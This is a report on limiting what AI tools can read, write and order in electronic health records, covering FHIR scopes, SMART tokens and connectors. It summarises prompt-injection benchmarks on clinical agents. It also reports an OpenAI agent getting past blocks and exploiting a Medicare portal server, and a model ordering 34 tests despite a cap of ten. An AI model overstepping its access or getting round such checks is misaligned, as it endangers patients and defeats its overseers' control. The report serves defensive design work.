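# Technical limits on what AI tools can read, write and order in electronic health records

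## How AI tools reach a patient's record and where a limit can be set

An electronic health record (EHR) is the clinical system that stores patients' records and lets hospital staff document care and place orders. It holds notes, test results, medication lists and letters, often from many years and several hospitals. Epic, the largest EHR vendor, has 43.7% of the acute-care market and claims more than 3,700 hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). Hospitals are now connecting these systems to AI tools, meaning any software built on an AI model that reads from or acts on the EHR. Such a tool may read a chart, write a note, prepare an order or change which patient staff see first. A hospital can limit each of these actions in several places, and how well a limit holds when the model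 makes a mistake depends greatly on where it is set.

An order is a clinician's formal request for something to be done, such as the pharmacy supplying a drug or the laboratory running a blood test. Preparing an order and signing it are separate acts. A member of staff can enter the test, the date and the reason, but the EHR holds the order as unsigned, and it has no effect until an authorised clinician signs it. The signature tells the laboratory to proceed and records who made the decision. Hospitals relied on this separation well before they had AI tools. Students and nurses often prepare orders that they are not allowed to sign, and the same arrangement suits software just as well.

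### Records as resources

Programs outside the EHR need a common format to access the patient's record. They usually use FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a format published by HL7, an organisation that writes technical standards for health data. FHIR represents each item in the record as a type of "resource". A laboratory result or a blood pressure reading is an Observation, a prescription is a MedicationRequest, and a request for a test or a referral is a ServiceRequest.

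HL7 defines a small set of operations that software uses to work on resources. Read fetches the current contents of one resource. Search returns the resources of a type that match some criteria, such as one patient's potassium results. Create adds a new resource, update changes a resource or creates it if it does not exist yet, and delete removes one. Each server's owner chooses which operations to offer on which types, and the server must publish the list. If a hospital's server offers no delete operation on clinical notes, no program that connects through FHIR can delete them. HL7 also notes that the interface itself does not handle authentication, authorization or the collection of audit data, so other components have to.

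*PhysicianBench* (2026) tests AI agents on physicians' tasks in a simulated EHR. An agent reads problem lists, results and notes with GET web requests, and creates medication orders, referrals, appointments and messages to patients with POST requests. Both go to the same FHIR interface, so a hospital that knows just that a tool "uses FHIR" cannot tell whether it can only read records or can also create orders and messages.

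### Language models, tool calls and agents

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text, using patterns learned from a very large amount of writing. It cannot open a chart on its own, so other software has to send it the chart's contents and pass its output back.

The usual mechanism for this is the tool call. A developer gives the model a list of functions, each with a name and a description of the inputs it takes. When the model outputs a request in the right form (search observations, this patient, potassium), ordinary software runs the function and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. In the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specification, part of a widely used standard for connecting models to other systems, such functions are "model-controlled": the model's output, rather than a person's click, determines which function runs. (Programmers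 call the functions themselves "tools", which is unfortunate, since the whole product is also a tool. Here "AI tool" always means the product.)

An agent is an AI tool that chooses its own sequence of steps. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare*, use a looser definition that requires any one of four properties: steps whose output shapes later steps, calls to outside tools, memory across steps, or several modules that divide the work. Answering a single medical question does not qualify. A hospital can inspect a fixed program and list every request it will send, but no one can do this for an agent, so access limits have to cover any request that might arrive. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, similarly argue that agents increase the need for bounded permissions and for records of what the system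 did.

### One request, followed through six points

A discharge assistant, for example, could read a patient's chart, draft the discharge summary and propose a follow-up blood test. Such a tool would modestly extend what already exists. ECU Health, a health system in North Carolina, runs an agent that summarises records for case managers before discharge-planning rounds (HLTH, *Epic, Advocate Health and ECU Health Demonstrate Early AI Agent Deployments*, 2026). *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) tests a fuller version in simulation, giving an agent nine functions that read the EHR and three that write to it. The agent uses the writing functions mainly in discharge planning.

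Suppose a doctor signs in, opens the chart of a patient who is going home on a new diuretic, and starts the assistant. The model reads the chart and drafts the discharge summary. It then outputs a request to create an order for a potassium test in a week. A rule about that request can be applied at six points on the way to the stored record.

| Point | Who can change the rule | Information available there | If the model misbehaves |
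|---|---|---|---|
| Model's instructions | The vendor, or hospital staff who configure the tool | All the text in front of the model, including the chart | The rule fails, because only the model applies it |
| Connector | The developers who run it, at the vendor or the hospital | The function, its inputs and the data that comes back | Holds, if the model has no other route to the EHR |
| Authorization server | The hospital's EHR administrators | The application, the signed-in person and the permissions requested, but no individual order | Holds, because the decision comes before the model's output |
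| FHIR interface | The EHR vendor, and the hospital within the vendor's settings | The credential and the whole request | Holds for every request that uses the interface |
| EHR's own rules | The hospital's security and clinical systems staff | The person's role, the patient, the kind of order and its signature | Holds for every request that passes through the EHR |
| Database | Database administrators | The account that connects and the data it touches, usually not the clinician | Holds, but too coarsely to tell a good order from a bad one |

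The instructions are text that the model receives before the chart, telling it, for example, to prepare test orders for the doctor to sign, order no medication and stay within this patient's record. Staff can rewrite them quickly. When users at ECU Health complained that the discharge agent's summaries were too long, the hospital adjusted the prompt right after launch, and HLTH reports that satisfaction rose substantially. But the instructions only influence the model's output. The model may misinterpret them, or a passage in the chart may cause it to depart from them, a problem called prompt injection.

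The connector is the program that turns the model's request into a call to the EHR. A server that follows the Model Context Protocol is one kind. An earlier version of the Model Context Protocol (2025) requires servers to validate every input and to implement access controls, while it merely recommends that the software on the user's side ask for confirmation before a sensitive operation. In the discharge benchmark, every call has to include a patient identifier. A connector can compare that identifier with the chart the doctor actually opened and refuse a mismatch, so that a confused model cannot wander into the next patient's record. *MCP Server Architecture Patterns for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) recommends building the connector as a gateway for all data access, which gives developers a single place to enforce the rules at the price of an extra network step on every read. All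 of this depends on the gateway being the only way through. An agent that can run its own code and get hold of the credential can simply go around it. (Epic's "Connectors", which Landi (2026), in *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*, reports, are a product that lets Epic's own agents reach outside applications, so the name there means something else.)

The authorization server set the assistant's permissions earlier, when the doctor started it. Under HL7's *SMART App Launch*, the specification for how an application obtains permission to use a FHIR interface, the application requests access and the server decides according to the hospital's policy. If the server approves the request, it issues an access token, a short-lived credential that the application sends with each later request. The token carries scopes, which name the types of resource and the operations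 it permits, and the server may grant fewer than the application requested. Nothing the model outputs afterwards changes the grant. However, scopes can be too broad. In HL7's example, an application that only needs to add blood pressure readings receives a permission that also lets it add other observations. Similarly, a plain permission to create service requests would cover an MRI scan as well as the potassium test.

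At the FHIR interface, software checks the requested operation against the token's scopes. If the model's request had been to delete a note, the software would have rejected it here. If a request passes, the EHR applies its own rules about what this doctor may do and who must sign which orders. HL7 states that its specification works on top of those rules and does not describe them. An application acting for the doctor gets no more access than the doctor has, and the EHR can refuse a write that the token appears to allow.

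Search failures can be harder to notice, because the EHR may report success but leave out some results. The assistant could then draft a summary from a partial chart without any error appearing. For the potassium test, the signature rule is what matters. If the hospital has set it up properly, the EHR saves the order unsigned and doesn't send it to the laboratory until the doctor signs.

The database is the last layer a request reaches, and it has the least information about that request. An EHR commonly connects to it under the EHR's own account, in which case requests from the doctor and the assistant look the same. Database permissions can block a program that shouldn't have access, but they are poorly suited to expressing clinical rules. The gateway example in *MCP Server Architecture Patterns* connects directly to a document database, which is reasonable for general software. In a hospital,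 this design would be a poor choice because it would bypass the authorization server, the FHIR interface and the EHR's rules, leaving the connector as the only check that could distinguish one order from another.

### Instructions, technical controls and least privilege

An instruction is text that tells the model what it may or may not do, such as a sentence in the prompt that forbids signing orders. It works only if the model complies. A technical control is a check by software outside the model, which refuses a forbidden action whatever the model outputs. For example, an EHR that rejects the assistant's signature on an order does so equally well whether the model misunderstood, an attacker manipulated it or the code around it has a bug.

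However, a technical control enforces whatever rule somebody wrote, even a bad one. If an administrator grants the assistant permission to read every chart in the hospital, the software will allow it. The principle of least privilege addresses this by giving an identity only the permissions its task needs. HL7 advises developers that an application that only displays allergies should ask to read and search allergy records, but not to change them, even if a broader permission is convenient. The discharge assistant needs permission to read the relevant parts of one patient's chart, create one draft summary and create unsigned orders for a short list of blood tests. It does not need permission to sign, to delete or to open a second chart. Even with these limits, an order for a potassium test on the wrong date would pass every check, and the doctor would have to catch it.

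### Kinds of tool, by the permissions they need

Grouping AI products by what they have to read and write is more useful for setting limits than grouping them by user, which vendors tend to do. Epic, for example, has Art for clinicians, Emmie for patients and Penny for billing (MedCity News, 2026).

A chart search tool needs the widest read access but no write access. Epic's planned search in Art draws on notes, orders, medications, imaging and billing data, according to Becker's Hospital Review. OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) describes a similar use, in which a clinician asks what has changed since the last visit and gets a summary that points back to the chart. Without write access, such a tool can expose information or give a wrong answer, but it cannot alter the record.

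An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the note, so it needs the identity of the patient and the visit, perhaps some background, and permission to save one kind of document as a draft. Stanford Health Care has drafted more than a million notes with Microsoft's scribe, which writes directly into the EHR, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Which AI companies health systems are betting on* (2026). Epic's scribe also recommends orders, according to TechTarget's *Epic's AI Charting goes live* (2026). A hospital that approved a scribe only to take notes should review its permissions again when the product adds such a feature.

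Tools that prepare orders need to read medications, allergies and recent results, and need permission to create unsigned orders. Triage means deciding how urgently a patient, message or study needs attention. A triage tool reads the message or scan and may write only a priority label. Although this permission is narrow, the label can determine how long a sick person waits. Scheduling tools need to see free slots and to book, move or cancel appointments, but they can usually work without clinical notes.

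Some products fit more than one of these categories. An Epic tool reads chest X-ray reports, records an incidental finding in the chart and books the follow-up appointment, according to TechTarget's *Epic doubles down on AI growth with rapid capability expansion*. A hospital that classified it only as a scheduling tool would overlook its ability to read reports and write to the chart.

### Deployment in 2026

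Health systems' own statements suggest that agents are common in administration and still rare in clinical decisions. Intermountain Health told Becker's Hospital Review that an agent had sorted more than 150,000 IT incidents in five months, and its call-centre agents confirm, move and cancel appointments. On the clinical side, an executive at Northwestern Medicine said that "we're still in the first inning", and Mass General Brigham said that it had not broadly deployed autonomous clinical agents. The Northwestern executive explained that a hospital can tolerate some mistakes in coding or paperwork, but almost none where patient safety is at stake. By July, Advocate Health had agents preparing summaries for pharmacists who verify medication orders, and ECU Health had agents for transfers and discharge planning. These agents mostly read charts and write summaries for staff, although HLTH calls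 them autonomous. Advocate's infusion agents go further and automate parts of scheduling and messages to patients. Investment is ahead of clinical use. In a survey by Deloitte, 61% of respondents were building agents or had secured a budget for them, though Constellation Research's *Healthcare value chain eyes agentic AI efficiencies* puts the sample at 100 American technology executives, half of them from health insurers, so the figure is weak evidence about hospital wards. Epic expects to make its platform for building custom agents widely available in 2027, and in October 2026 it was still exploring agents for routine visits, as Diaz (2026) reported in *Epic explores AI agents for routine visits*.

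## Why an instruction to the model does not limit access

The discharge assistant's prompt might instruct the model to read only the chart the doctor has opened. The model's requests will usually stay within that chart, but sometimes they won't because of how a language model receives its input.

### One stream of text

When the doctor starts the assistant, software puts together one long text for the model. It usually begins with the hospital's instructions, followed by the doctor's request, the chart and the results of any functions that have run. Markers separate these parts, and developers train models to give the instructions more weight than the rest. The model learns this weighting from examples and applies it imperfectly.

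A language model receives a letter from another hospital in the same stream of text as its own hospital's rules, so it can mistake text in the letter for instructions. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines prompt injection as an input that the model interprets as instructions rather than data. Databases had a similar problem. If a program pastes whatever a user types into a database command, a malicious user can type part of a command where the program expects a name. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the name separately, so that the database never runs the name as a command, but language models have no equivalent.

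A model usually follows its instructions but sometimes fails to, and how often it fails depends on the model, the wording of the instructions and the rest of the text it receives. Most products also choose the model's words partly at random, so the same chart and instructions can produce an acceptable request one time and a forbidden one the next. A connector that compares patient identifiers does not vary in this way, so if the comparison is correct, it will be correct for every request.

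A model may depart from its instructions by mistake, because of prompt injection by an attacker, or by taking steps nobody requested in order to finish a task. A hospital that defends only against prompt injection will still have the other two problems.

### Plain error

Even without an attacker, the assistant might output the identifier of another patient with the same surname, or request the right test for the wrong date. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (Kearns, 2026) gives a rough idea of how often models make mistakes in routine medical paperwork. Kearns built two versions of an application that writes reports on hospital visits, and generated 800 reports from invented patient records with five small, cheap models. A report counted as accurate only if the application called the right functions, completed every mandatory field, invented nothing and gave the results of the Covid-19 tools correctly.

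In the better version, with no attack under way, 86.5% of reports met this standard, so about one in seven did not. On the more complicated Covid-19 reports, the best model reached 97.5% and the weakest 67.5%. A failure can be as mild as an empty field, so one in seven is not the rate at which a model would open the wrong chart. But even on these narrow tasks with a fixed template, the models didn't reliably do what the application specified.

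### Prompt injection: the tests on agents

An EHR contains a lot of text that the hospital's staff did not write, such as referral letters and messages from patients. Goh and colleagues identify imported clinical notes and external documents as a route for injection. Someone who gets text into one of them may be able to steer a model that reads it later, even without an EHR account. Researchers call this an indirect attack, as distinct from a direct attack, in which the user tries to get the model to break its rules.

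*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test so far. The team simulated more than 50 systems, including a hospital with 22 functions modelled on an open-source FHIR connector. Agents had to diagnose patients, plan treatment and prepare bills. An automated attacker refined each attack for up to ten rounds against a stand-in agent, such as one running GPT-5.1, and the team replayed the successful attacks on other agents. The medical attacks aimed at eight kinds of harm, including a false diagnosis, a needlessly expensive test, a prescription that ignored an allergy and the disclosure of personal details. Software then inspected the simulated hospital to see whether the harm had happened, which is a much better measure than whether the model's reply sounded compliant.

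The table gives results for the medical tasks. The agent software runs the model step by step and carries out its tool calls.

| Model and agent software | Ordinary tasks completed | Indirect attacks that succeeded | Direct attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, OpenAI Agents SDK | 66.3% | 47.2% | 71.1% |
| GPT-5.4, OpenAI Agents SDK | 86.1% | 37.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-5.2, OpenClaw | 68.4% | 48.2% | 43.1% |
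| GPT-5.5, OpenClaw | 91.0% | 19.1% | 30.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, OpenClaw | 91.0% | 65.9% | 81.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Code | 66.4% | 51.7% | 75.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 57.8% | 16.6% | 54.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Google ADK | 81.9% | 49.1% | 62.7% |

In tests by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5.4 did clinical work better than GPT-5.2 and also resisted manipulation better, although they write that it resists manipulation less well. It completed about 20 percentage points more of the ordinary tasks, and attacks on it succeeded about 10 percentage points less often by either route. Of the eight harms, only prescribing despite an allergy became more common under direct attack, rising from 80.0% to 83.3%. The newer model's resistance was still poor, even though it had become quite good at the job.

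The comparison between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro is more useful to a hospital choosing a product. Both models completed the same share of ordinary tasks with the same agent software, but indirect attacks succeeded more than three times as often against DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A pilot that measures only the quality of the work would not detect this difference. The agent software also matters for some attacks. Moving GPT-5.2 from OpenAI's software to OpenClaw lowered the success rate of direct attacks from 71.1% to 43.1% but did not lower the rate for indirect attacks.

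In one case, the agent's prompt said not to order ten or more tests for any patient, but under a direct attack Claude Opus 4.6 ordered 34. It also reached the correct diagnosis, so its medical reasoning was apparently fine. A counter in the connector, which takes a few lines of code, would have blocked the tenth order and every one after it.

Some failures required no crafted attack. Agents prescribed a drug to which the patient was allergic in 23.3% to 66.7% of cases when a user simply told them to. No agent gave out unnecessary personal details when asked just as plainly. Chen and colleagues suspect that safety training covers privacy well but allergies badly. Whatever the cause, a hospital can't assume that a model that refuses one kind of request will refuse another.

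These percentages don't measure how often attacks on a real hospital would work. The team selected attacks that had already worked on a stand-in agent, which probably raises the success rates against models related to it. Many of the indirect attacks were placed in the descriptions of functions, or in "skills" (packages of extra instructions for an agent), rather than in patient data. A hospital that writes its own connector controls those descriptions. Across all 14 domains in the study, attacks through skills succeeded against GPT-5.4 in 83.3% of cases, compared with 22.2% for text planted in data the agent read. But even 22.2% is far too high a failure rate for a control on access to medical records.

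### Measuring harm rather than obedience

An attack can change a model's answer without endangering anyone, for instance by adding a false citation. Lee, Jang and Choi (2026), in *MPIB*, therefore scored answers by their likely clinical consequences. Their benchmark has 9,697 cases, which include ordinary medical questions, direct attacks, and indirect attacks in which one of the reference documents supplied to the model is corrupt. A judge, itself a language model, rates each answer's severity from 0 to 4. The Clinical Harm Event Rate is the share of attacked cases that score 3 or 4:

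Clinical Harm Event Rate = attacked cases with severity of at least 3 ÷ all attacked cases

Under indirect attack, 59.4% of the answers from Qwen-2.5-32B were at least moderately harmful (severity 2 or more), but only 1.6% were severely harmful. Across the 13 models, with no defence in place, the severe-harm rate ranged from 64.2% to 98.5% for direct attacks and from 1.6% to 64.1% for indirect ones.

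Lee and colleagues then tried firmer instructions, telling the models to put the system's instructions above any text in the documents. Severe harm from direct attacks rose in 6 of the 13 models, and severe harm from indirect attacks rose in 8. Each rate is based on fewer than 70 cases, so some of these increases reflect a change in a single answer, but MedGemma 4B went from 88.1% to 100% under direct attack. A separate small model that rewrote the user's question to remove commands worked better. It reduced severe harm from direct attacks in all 13 models, although the lowest rate was still 50.7%.

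There is some reason to doubt the absolute rates. All 13 models are open models of older generations, such as Llama 3.1, and they answered questions rather than acting on a record. The judge also returned malformed output in 27.2% of the attacked cases, and Lee and colleagues counted all of these as harmful, which is defensible for a safety benchmark but raises the rates. The more durable finding is that firmer wording did not help consistently, and nobody could have predicted which models it would make worse.

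### What access limits stopped

The two versions of Kearns's application allow a more direct comparison between instructing a model and restricting its access. The first version gave a single agent every function and all the data. It also used one continuous conversation for all users, so an attack in one person's request could retrieve another patient's report. The redesign divided the work among several agents and gave each a list of permitted functions, which other software enforced. It also assembled prompts on the server, started each call with no history from earlier ones, and screened incoming text for signs of an attack.

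Kearns ran 500 attack trials. Attacks through retrieved records succeeded in 31% of trials on the first version and 10% on the redesign. Attacks through free-text fields in the visit record succeeded in 42% of trials on the first version and 25% on the redesign. In a third group, a signed-in user altered the request on its way to the server, and 59% of these attacks succeeded on the first version. The redesign removed that route because the server no longer built prompts from anything the user's browser sent.

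The results look quite different when grouped by what the attacker was trying to achieve:

| Aim of the attack | Trials on each version | Success, first version | Success, redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the Covid-19 diagnosis | 80 | 58.8% | 40.0% |
| Disclose data or hidden instructions | 70 | 12.9% | 4.3% |
| Make the agent call a function it should not | 25 | 28.0% | 0% |
| Replace the report with other text | 25 | 40.0% | 0% |

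Seven function-call attacks worked on the first version and none worked on the redesign, but the models had hardly become better at following instructions. In six of the seven, the model still output the forbidden call, and the software blocked it. Disclosure of patient records also fell from seven cases to none.

The redesign was less effective against attacks that changed the diagnosis. Of the 35 attacks that still succeeded, 32 altered the Covid-19 result. Against attacks through the free-text fields, the redesign made almost no difference (23 of 30 succeeded before and 22 after). An agent that writes reports has to read clinical notes and state a diagnosis, and those permissions are all an attacker needs to produce a false diagnosis. The same would be true of the discharge assistant. Text in an old letter could not make it sign an order if the EHR rejects its signature, but could make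 it include a false statement about the patient's kidneys in the draft summary.

Screening stopped at most 6 of the 43 additional attacks that the redesign blocked, and it missed instructions phrased like a doctor's note. The list of permitted functions stopped another 6. Kearns made all the changes at once, so it is unclear which of them stopped the other 31. One person designed, ran and scored the attacks, and the first version was easy to improve on. But the blocked calls are hard to dispute, because the software logged each one.

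### Steps beyond the request

An agent sometimes exceeds its limits because a forbidden step would help complete the task, even when it has misread nothing and no attacker is involved. When a server refuses a request, the model receives the refusal as more text, and may then report the problem or try another way to complete the task.

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending in Australia turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme, after failing to get non-public data from a government institute. This account comes from the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI told the agency that runs Medicare that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions through the public reporting page, without an account or password.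 The model read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file.

In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says the agent found a way around blocks that were telling it "no". OpenAI said its "models took actions we did not intend". The portal holds aggregate statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

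The portal had technical controls, but they failed because its old server would run commands that arrived through a public page. The breach was therefore not simply a case of a model defeating its instructions, and the portal was not a hospital EHR connection. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called the breach "not super-sophisticated" in Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI's internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models, and nothing outside the agent stopped its requests from reaching the portal's weak point. A list of permitted sites and operations would have narrowed what it could try.

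Government systems also failed to detect the breach. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August but emailed the agency only on 10 September, nearly twelve weeks after it happened. Kwon agreed that it might never have come to light without that email. Albanese said the investigation would examine why the systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). A hospital that gives an agent network access should first patch its old internal servers, since an agent may try to access systems that staff have ignored for years.

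Data can also leak when the software works as intended. In 2024, an Otter meeting assistant joined a meeting of doctors at an Ontario hospital through a recurring calendar invitation. It transcribed their discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to the 65 people on the invitation, some of whom no longer worked there. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) attributes this account to the authorities in Ontario. This case also involved no EHR connection. The assistant was performing its ordinary functions, so a model that followed instructions better would have done the same. The hospital had no check on what could join a clinical meeting, no up-to-date invitation list, and no step to stop the summary before it went out. Lack of approval is common in such cases. In a survey for the security company Imprivata, which Bettelheim also reports, 72% of health industry leaders said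 that AI tools or agents were going into use without formal IT approval.

### Would better models be enough?

This weakness may be temporary, because models are getting better at resisting attacks. In medical tests with the same agent software, indirect attacks succeeded against GPT-5.2 in 48.2% of cases and against GPT-5.5 in 19.1%. If the trend continues, a hospital might eventually trust a model to follow written rules as it trusts a well-trained employee.

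It is worth doing the arithmetic on a much better model. Let's say that the model breaks a rule in only 0.1% of its actions and that a hospital's AI tools take 20,000 actions a day (both figures are invented for illustration). That gives

0.001 × 20,000 = 20 failures a day.

Most of the 20 failures might be harmless, but in a few the model might open the wrong chart or create an order for the wrong patient. A model ten times as reliable would still fail twice a day. To fail only once in a 30-day month, it would need a failure rate of about 1 in 600,000.

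Showing that a model had achieved such a rate would also be difficult. A standard rule of thumb in statistics is that if *n* independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate is below 3/*n* with 95% confidence. To establish a rate below 1 in 600,000, the hospital would need about 1.8 million trials without a failure, which is 90 days of its entire traffic. It would have to repeat the test for each new version of the model. By comparison, a programmer needs a minute to read the rule that compares two patient identifiers and an afternoon to test its edge cases.

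An average failure rate is also a poor measure of the risk from attacks. Ordinary errors may occur more or less at random, but an attacker looks for inputs that cause failures and repeats them. A template letter that triggers a failure once could do so in every chart that contains it. A second model that checks the first one's proposed actions lowers the risk, but it can fail too.

Technical controls also fail, as the Medicare portal shows, but staff can find the fault in a control, fix it and confirm that the fix works. Changing a model's prompt may make failures rarer, but staff can't confirm that it has ended them. Better models are still useful because they make fewer forbidden requests and fewer mistakes that the controls wouldn't detect.

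### What instructions are still for

Fixed rules work poorly for decisions that require clinical judgement. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, attacks that led agents to order an unnecessarily expensive test or drug were among the most successful, because each order looked defensible by itself. Software can cap the number of tests or require approval for certain scans, but it can't determine from a list whether a particular patient's symptoms call for an MRI.

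Rules can also be too strict. Confining the discharge assistant to one chart is sensible for nearly all adults, but a newborn's discharge may depend on an infection recorded in the mother's chart. The hospital could write an exception for linked mothers and babies or leave that lookup to the doctor. An instruction such as "consult the mother's chart when relevant" would be more flexible than either, but it would be safe only if the software restricted which second chart the assistant could open.

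For the potassium test, software can determine everything except the date. The instructions can tell the model how to choose the date, perhaps a week after the patient starts the diuretic, and sooner if the patient has poor kidney function. A hospital can tolerate the model occasionally failing to follow such an instruction when the worst result is a badly timed draft order that the doctor has to correct.

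## Identity and access tokens: whose permissions the tool carries

Every request to the EHR carries an identity, which determines what the EHR allows. When a doctor opens a chart, the identity is the doctor's, but when the discharge assistant's connector requests the same chart, it may be the doctor's, the software's or a combination of the two, depending on how the hospital set up the connection. That setup limits the damage the tool can do when the model makes a mistake.

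### Three kinds of identity

A tool can log in as a clinician, with the clinician's username and password. It can use delegated access, in which it has its own registration with the EHR but acts for a signed-in person and can do no more than that person can. Or it can use a service account, which belongs to the software, for work that runs when no one is signed in.

| | Clinician's login | Delegated access | Service account |
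|---|---|---|---|
| What the tool can reach | Everything the clinician can see and do, including signing | The part of the clinician's access that the token's scopes cover | Whatever the hospital configured in advance, often many patients |
| What the log shows | The clinician, as if there were no tool | The clinician and the application, if the EHR records both | The application, but not who asked for the work |
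| What a thief gains | The whole account, until someone changes the password | With an access token for one patient, that patient's record for about an hour | With an access token, about five minutes; with the private key, new tokens until the hospital removes the key |

A hospital can end up with a tool that uses the clinician's login, though it is unlikely to choose this on purpose. HL7's *Best Practices* warns that if an application can't get lasting access through the proper route, its developer is likely to look for another, such as saving the user's password and simulating a login. An agent that clicks through the EHR's screens in a doctor's session creates much the same problem. The EHR can't tell the agent from the doctor, so it would accept the agent's signature on the potassium test, and preparing an order would no longer be separate from signing it. Sharing a login is also hard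 to reconcile with American rules that require a unique identity for each user.

Delegated access suits anything a doctor starts, including the discharge assistant. A service account suits jobs like the laboratory monitor described in HL7's *Backend Services*, which reviews incoming results for all admitted patients and raises alerts. If the hospital wanted draft summaries ready before the morning round, the assistant would need a service account too, because no doctor would be signed in when it ran. The hospital could give that account read-only access and store the drafts outside the record. When a doctor opened a draft, the assistant would use delegated access to write to the record.

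### A SMART launch, step by step

SMART on FHIR builds on OAuth 2.0, a general standard that lets an application obtain limited access without seeing the user's password. HL7's *App Launch* (current version 2.2.0) describes a sequence that would run as follows for the discharge assistant.

1. **Registration.** The hospital registers the assistant once with its authorization server. The developer supplies the exact address where the application starts and the addresses to which the server may send its replies, and the server assigns a client ID. An application on a secure server also registers a way to prove its identity, preferably a public key. One that runs entirely in a browser can't keep a secret, so it has no such proof.
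2. **Launch.** The doctor opens the patient's chart and starts the assistant. The EHR opens the registered address and passes along a code that stands for this session and this chart.
3. **Request.** The application sends the doctor's browser to the authorization server with the client ID, the launch code and the scopes it wants. It also makes up a random secret and sends a scrambled version of it (a hash, from which nobody can work out the original).
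4. **Grant.** The server applies the hospital's policy and may ask the doctor to approve. If it grants access, it sends the browser back with an authorization code, which usually expires within about a minute.
5. **Token.** The application exchanges the code for an access token and supplies the original secret. The server checks that the secret matches the hash from step 3, so a thief who intercepts only the code can't use it. The response states the scopes granted and can include the patient's identifier and the token's lifetime, which HL7 recommends keeping to an hour at most.
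6. **Call.** The connector attaches the token to each FHIR request. The FHIR server checks that the token has not expired, that it is meant for this server and that its scopes cover the request.
7. **Expiry.** Once the lifetime is over, the FHIR server rejects the token. An application that also received a refresh token can trade it for a new access token with the same scopes or fewer, but never more.

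An application requests a refresh token with the scope `online_access` or `offline_access`. The first kind of token works while the user remains online, and the second can keep working after the user has left. The discharge assistant needs neither, since drafting a summary takes minutes. HL7 advises servers to cancel an application's authorization if anyone uses the same refresh token twice, because a properly designed application uses each token once and a second use suggests that someone has a copy.

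The application's launch determines which patient its token covers. If the doctor moves to another chart halfway through, HL7 notes, the application is not automatically notified. The token still covers only the first patient, which is good for access control, but the doctor may be looking at one patient's chart while reading a draft about another. The assistant should therefore show the patient's name prominently.

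Sometimes a hospital will want to end access before the token expires. HL7's *SMART on FHIR Obligations and Capabilities*, part of the US Core requirements for American systems, requires servers to support introspection, a way to ask the authorization server whether a token is still valid. Its example configuration also lists an address for revoking tokens, but that entry is optional. A FHIR server that checks only a token's signature and expiry time will accept a revoked token until it expires, so revocation won't stop someone who has stolen one. Staff can check for this by revoking a test token and trying to use it.

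### When no one is signed in

SMART Backend Services is a way for a service account to get tokens. The hospital registers the software's public key and approves in advance the data it may access. To request a token, the software signs a short, single-use statement of its identity with its private key and sends it to the authorization server with the requested scopes. The server verifies the signature, confirms that the scopes were approved and issues a token.

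HL7 recommends a lifetime of 300 seconds for these tokens and advises servers not to issue refresh tokens, since the software can sign a new statement to get another token. To withdraw access, the hospital removes the client's key or registration, and any remaining token expires within five minutes. The private key needs protecting because anyone who copies it can keep requesting tokens from anywhere that can reach the server.

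The token's short lifetime doesn't limit how much a service account can access. No doctor's permissions limit the account either, so its access depends entirely on the policy an administrator wrote for it. HL7 also expects these accounts to use scopes that aren't tied to one patient. A hospital and developer can agree to use single-patient scopes instead, but they then need a way outside the standard to identify the patient.

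### How to read a scope

The scope `patient/Observation.rs` has three parts: whose data the application may use, which type of resource it may access, and which operations it may perform. HL7's *App Launch* defines three prefixes for the first part.

- `patient/` covers one patient, normally the one whose chart was open at launch. The scope itself does not name the patient.
- `user/` covers everything the signed-in person can access, which for a hospital doctor may be thousands of charts.
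- `system/` covers what the hospital has configured for the software itself, with no person involved.

The part of a scope after the full stop consists of one or more of five letters: `c` for create, `r` for read, `u` for update, `d` for delete and `s` for search. They must appear in that order, and a server may ignore or reject a scope ending in `.dus`. The rule prevents a mistake in handling scopes from version 1 of SMART, which used whole words. A poorly written server could take the letters `r` and `d` from `.read` and grant permission to delete.

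The older SMART permissions `.read` and `.write` are still in use. Oracle Health's *Authorization Framework* lists support for SMART 1.0.0 as well as 2.0.0, and servers use HL7's labels `permission-v1` and `permission-v2` to indicate which syntax they accept. In the newer syntax, `.read` is equivalent to `.rs` (read and search) and `.write` to `.cud` (create, update and delete). A hospital that grants an old-style write permission to a tool that only needs to save drafts therefore also allows it to delete, unless something else in the EHR blocks deletion.

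An asterisk in place of the resource type means every type the server offers, now or in the future. If a hospital adds genetic data to its FHIR server next year, an application with `patient/*.rs` could read it without new authorization. It is also easy to request more access than a task needs. HL7's table of examples gives `patient/*.cruds` for reading all of a patient's data, although that scope also permits creating, changing and deleting it.

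A search limit narrows a scope further. For example, `patient/Observation.rs?category=laboratory` permits reading laboratory results but not observations about the patient's housing. In practice, the category value also includes the address of the code list that defines "laboratory". HL7 still classes more complex limits as experimental, such as one that allows only codes from a list of diabetes codes.

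Scopes add together, so an administrator can't restrict an existing token by adding a narrower scope. If a token carries both `patient/Observation.rs` and the version limited to laboratory results, the limit has no effect because the broader scope already covers all of the patient's observations.

### Scopes for the discharge assistant

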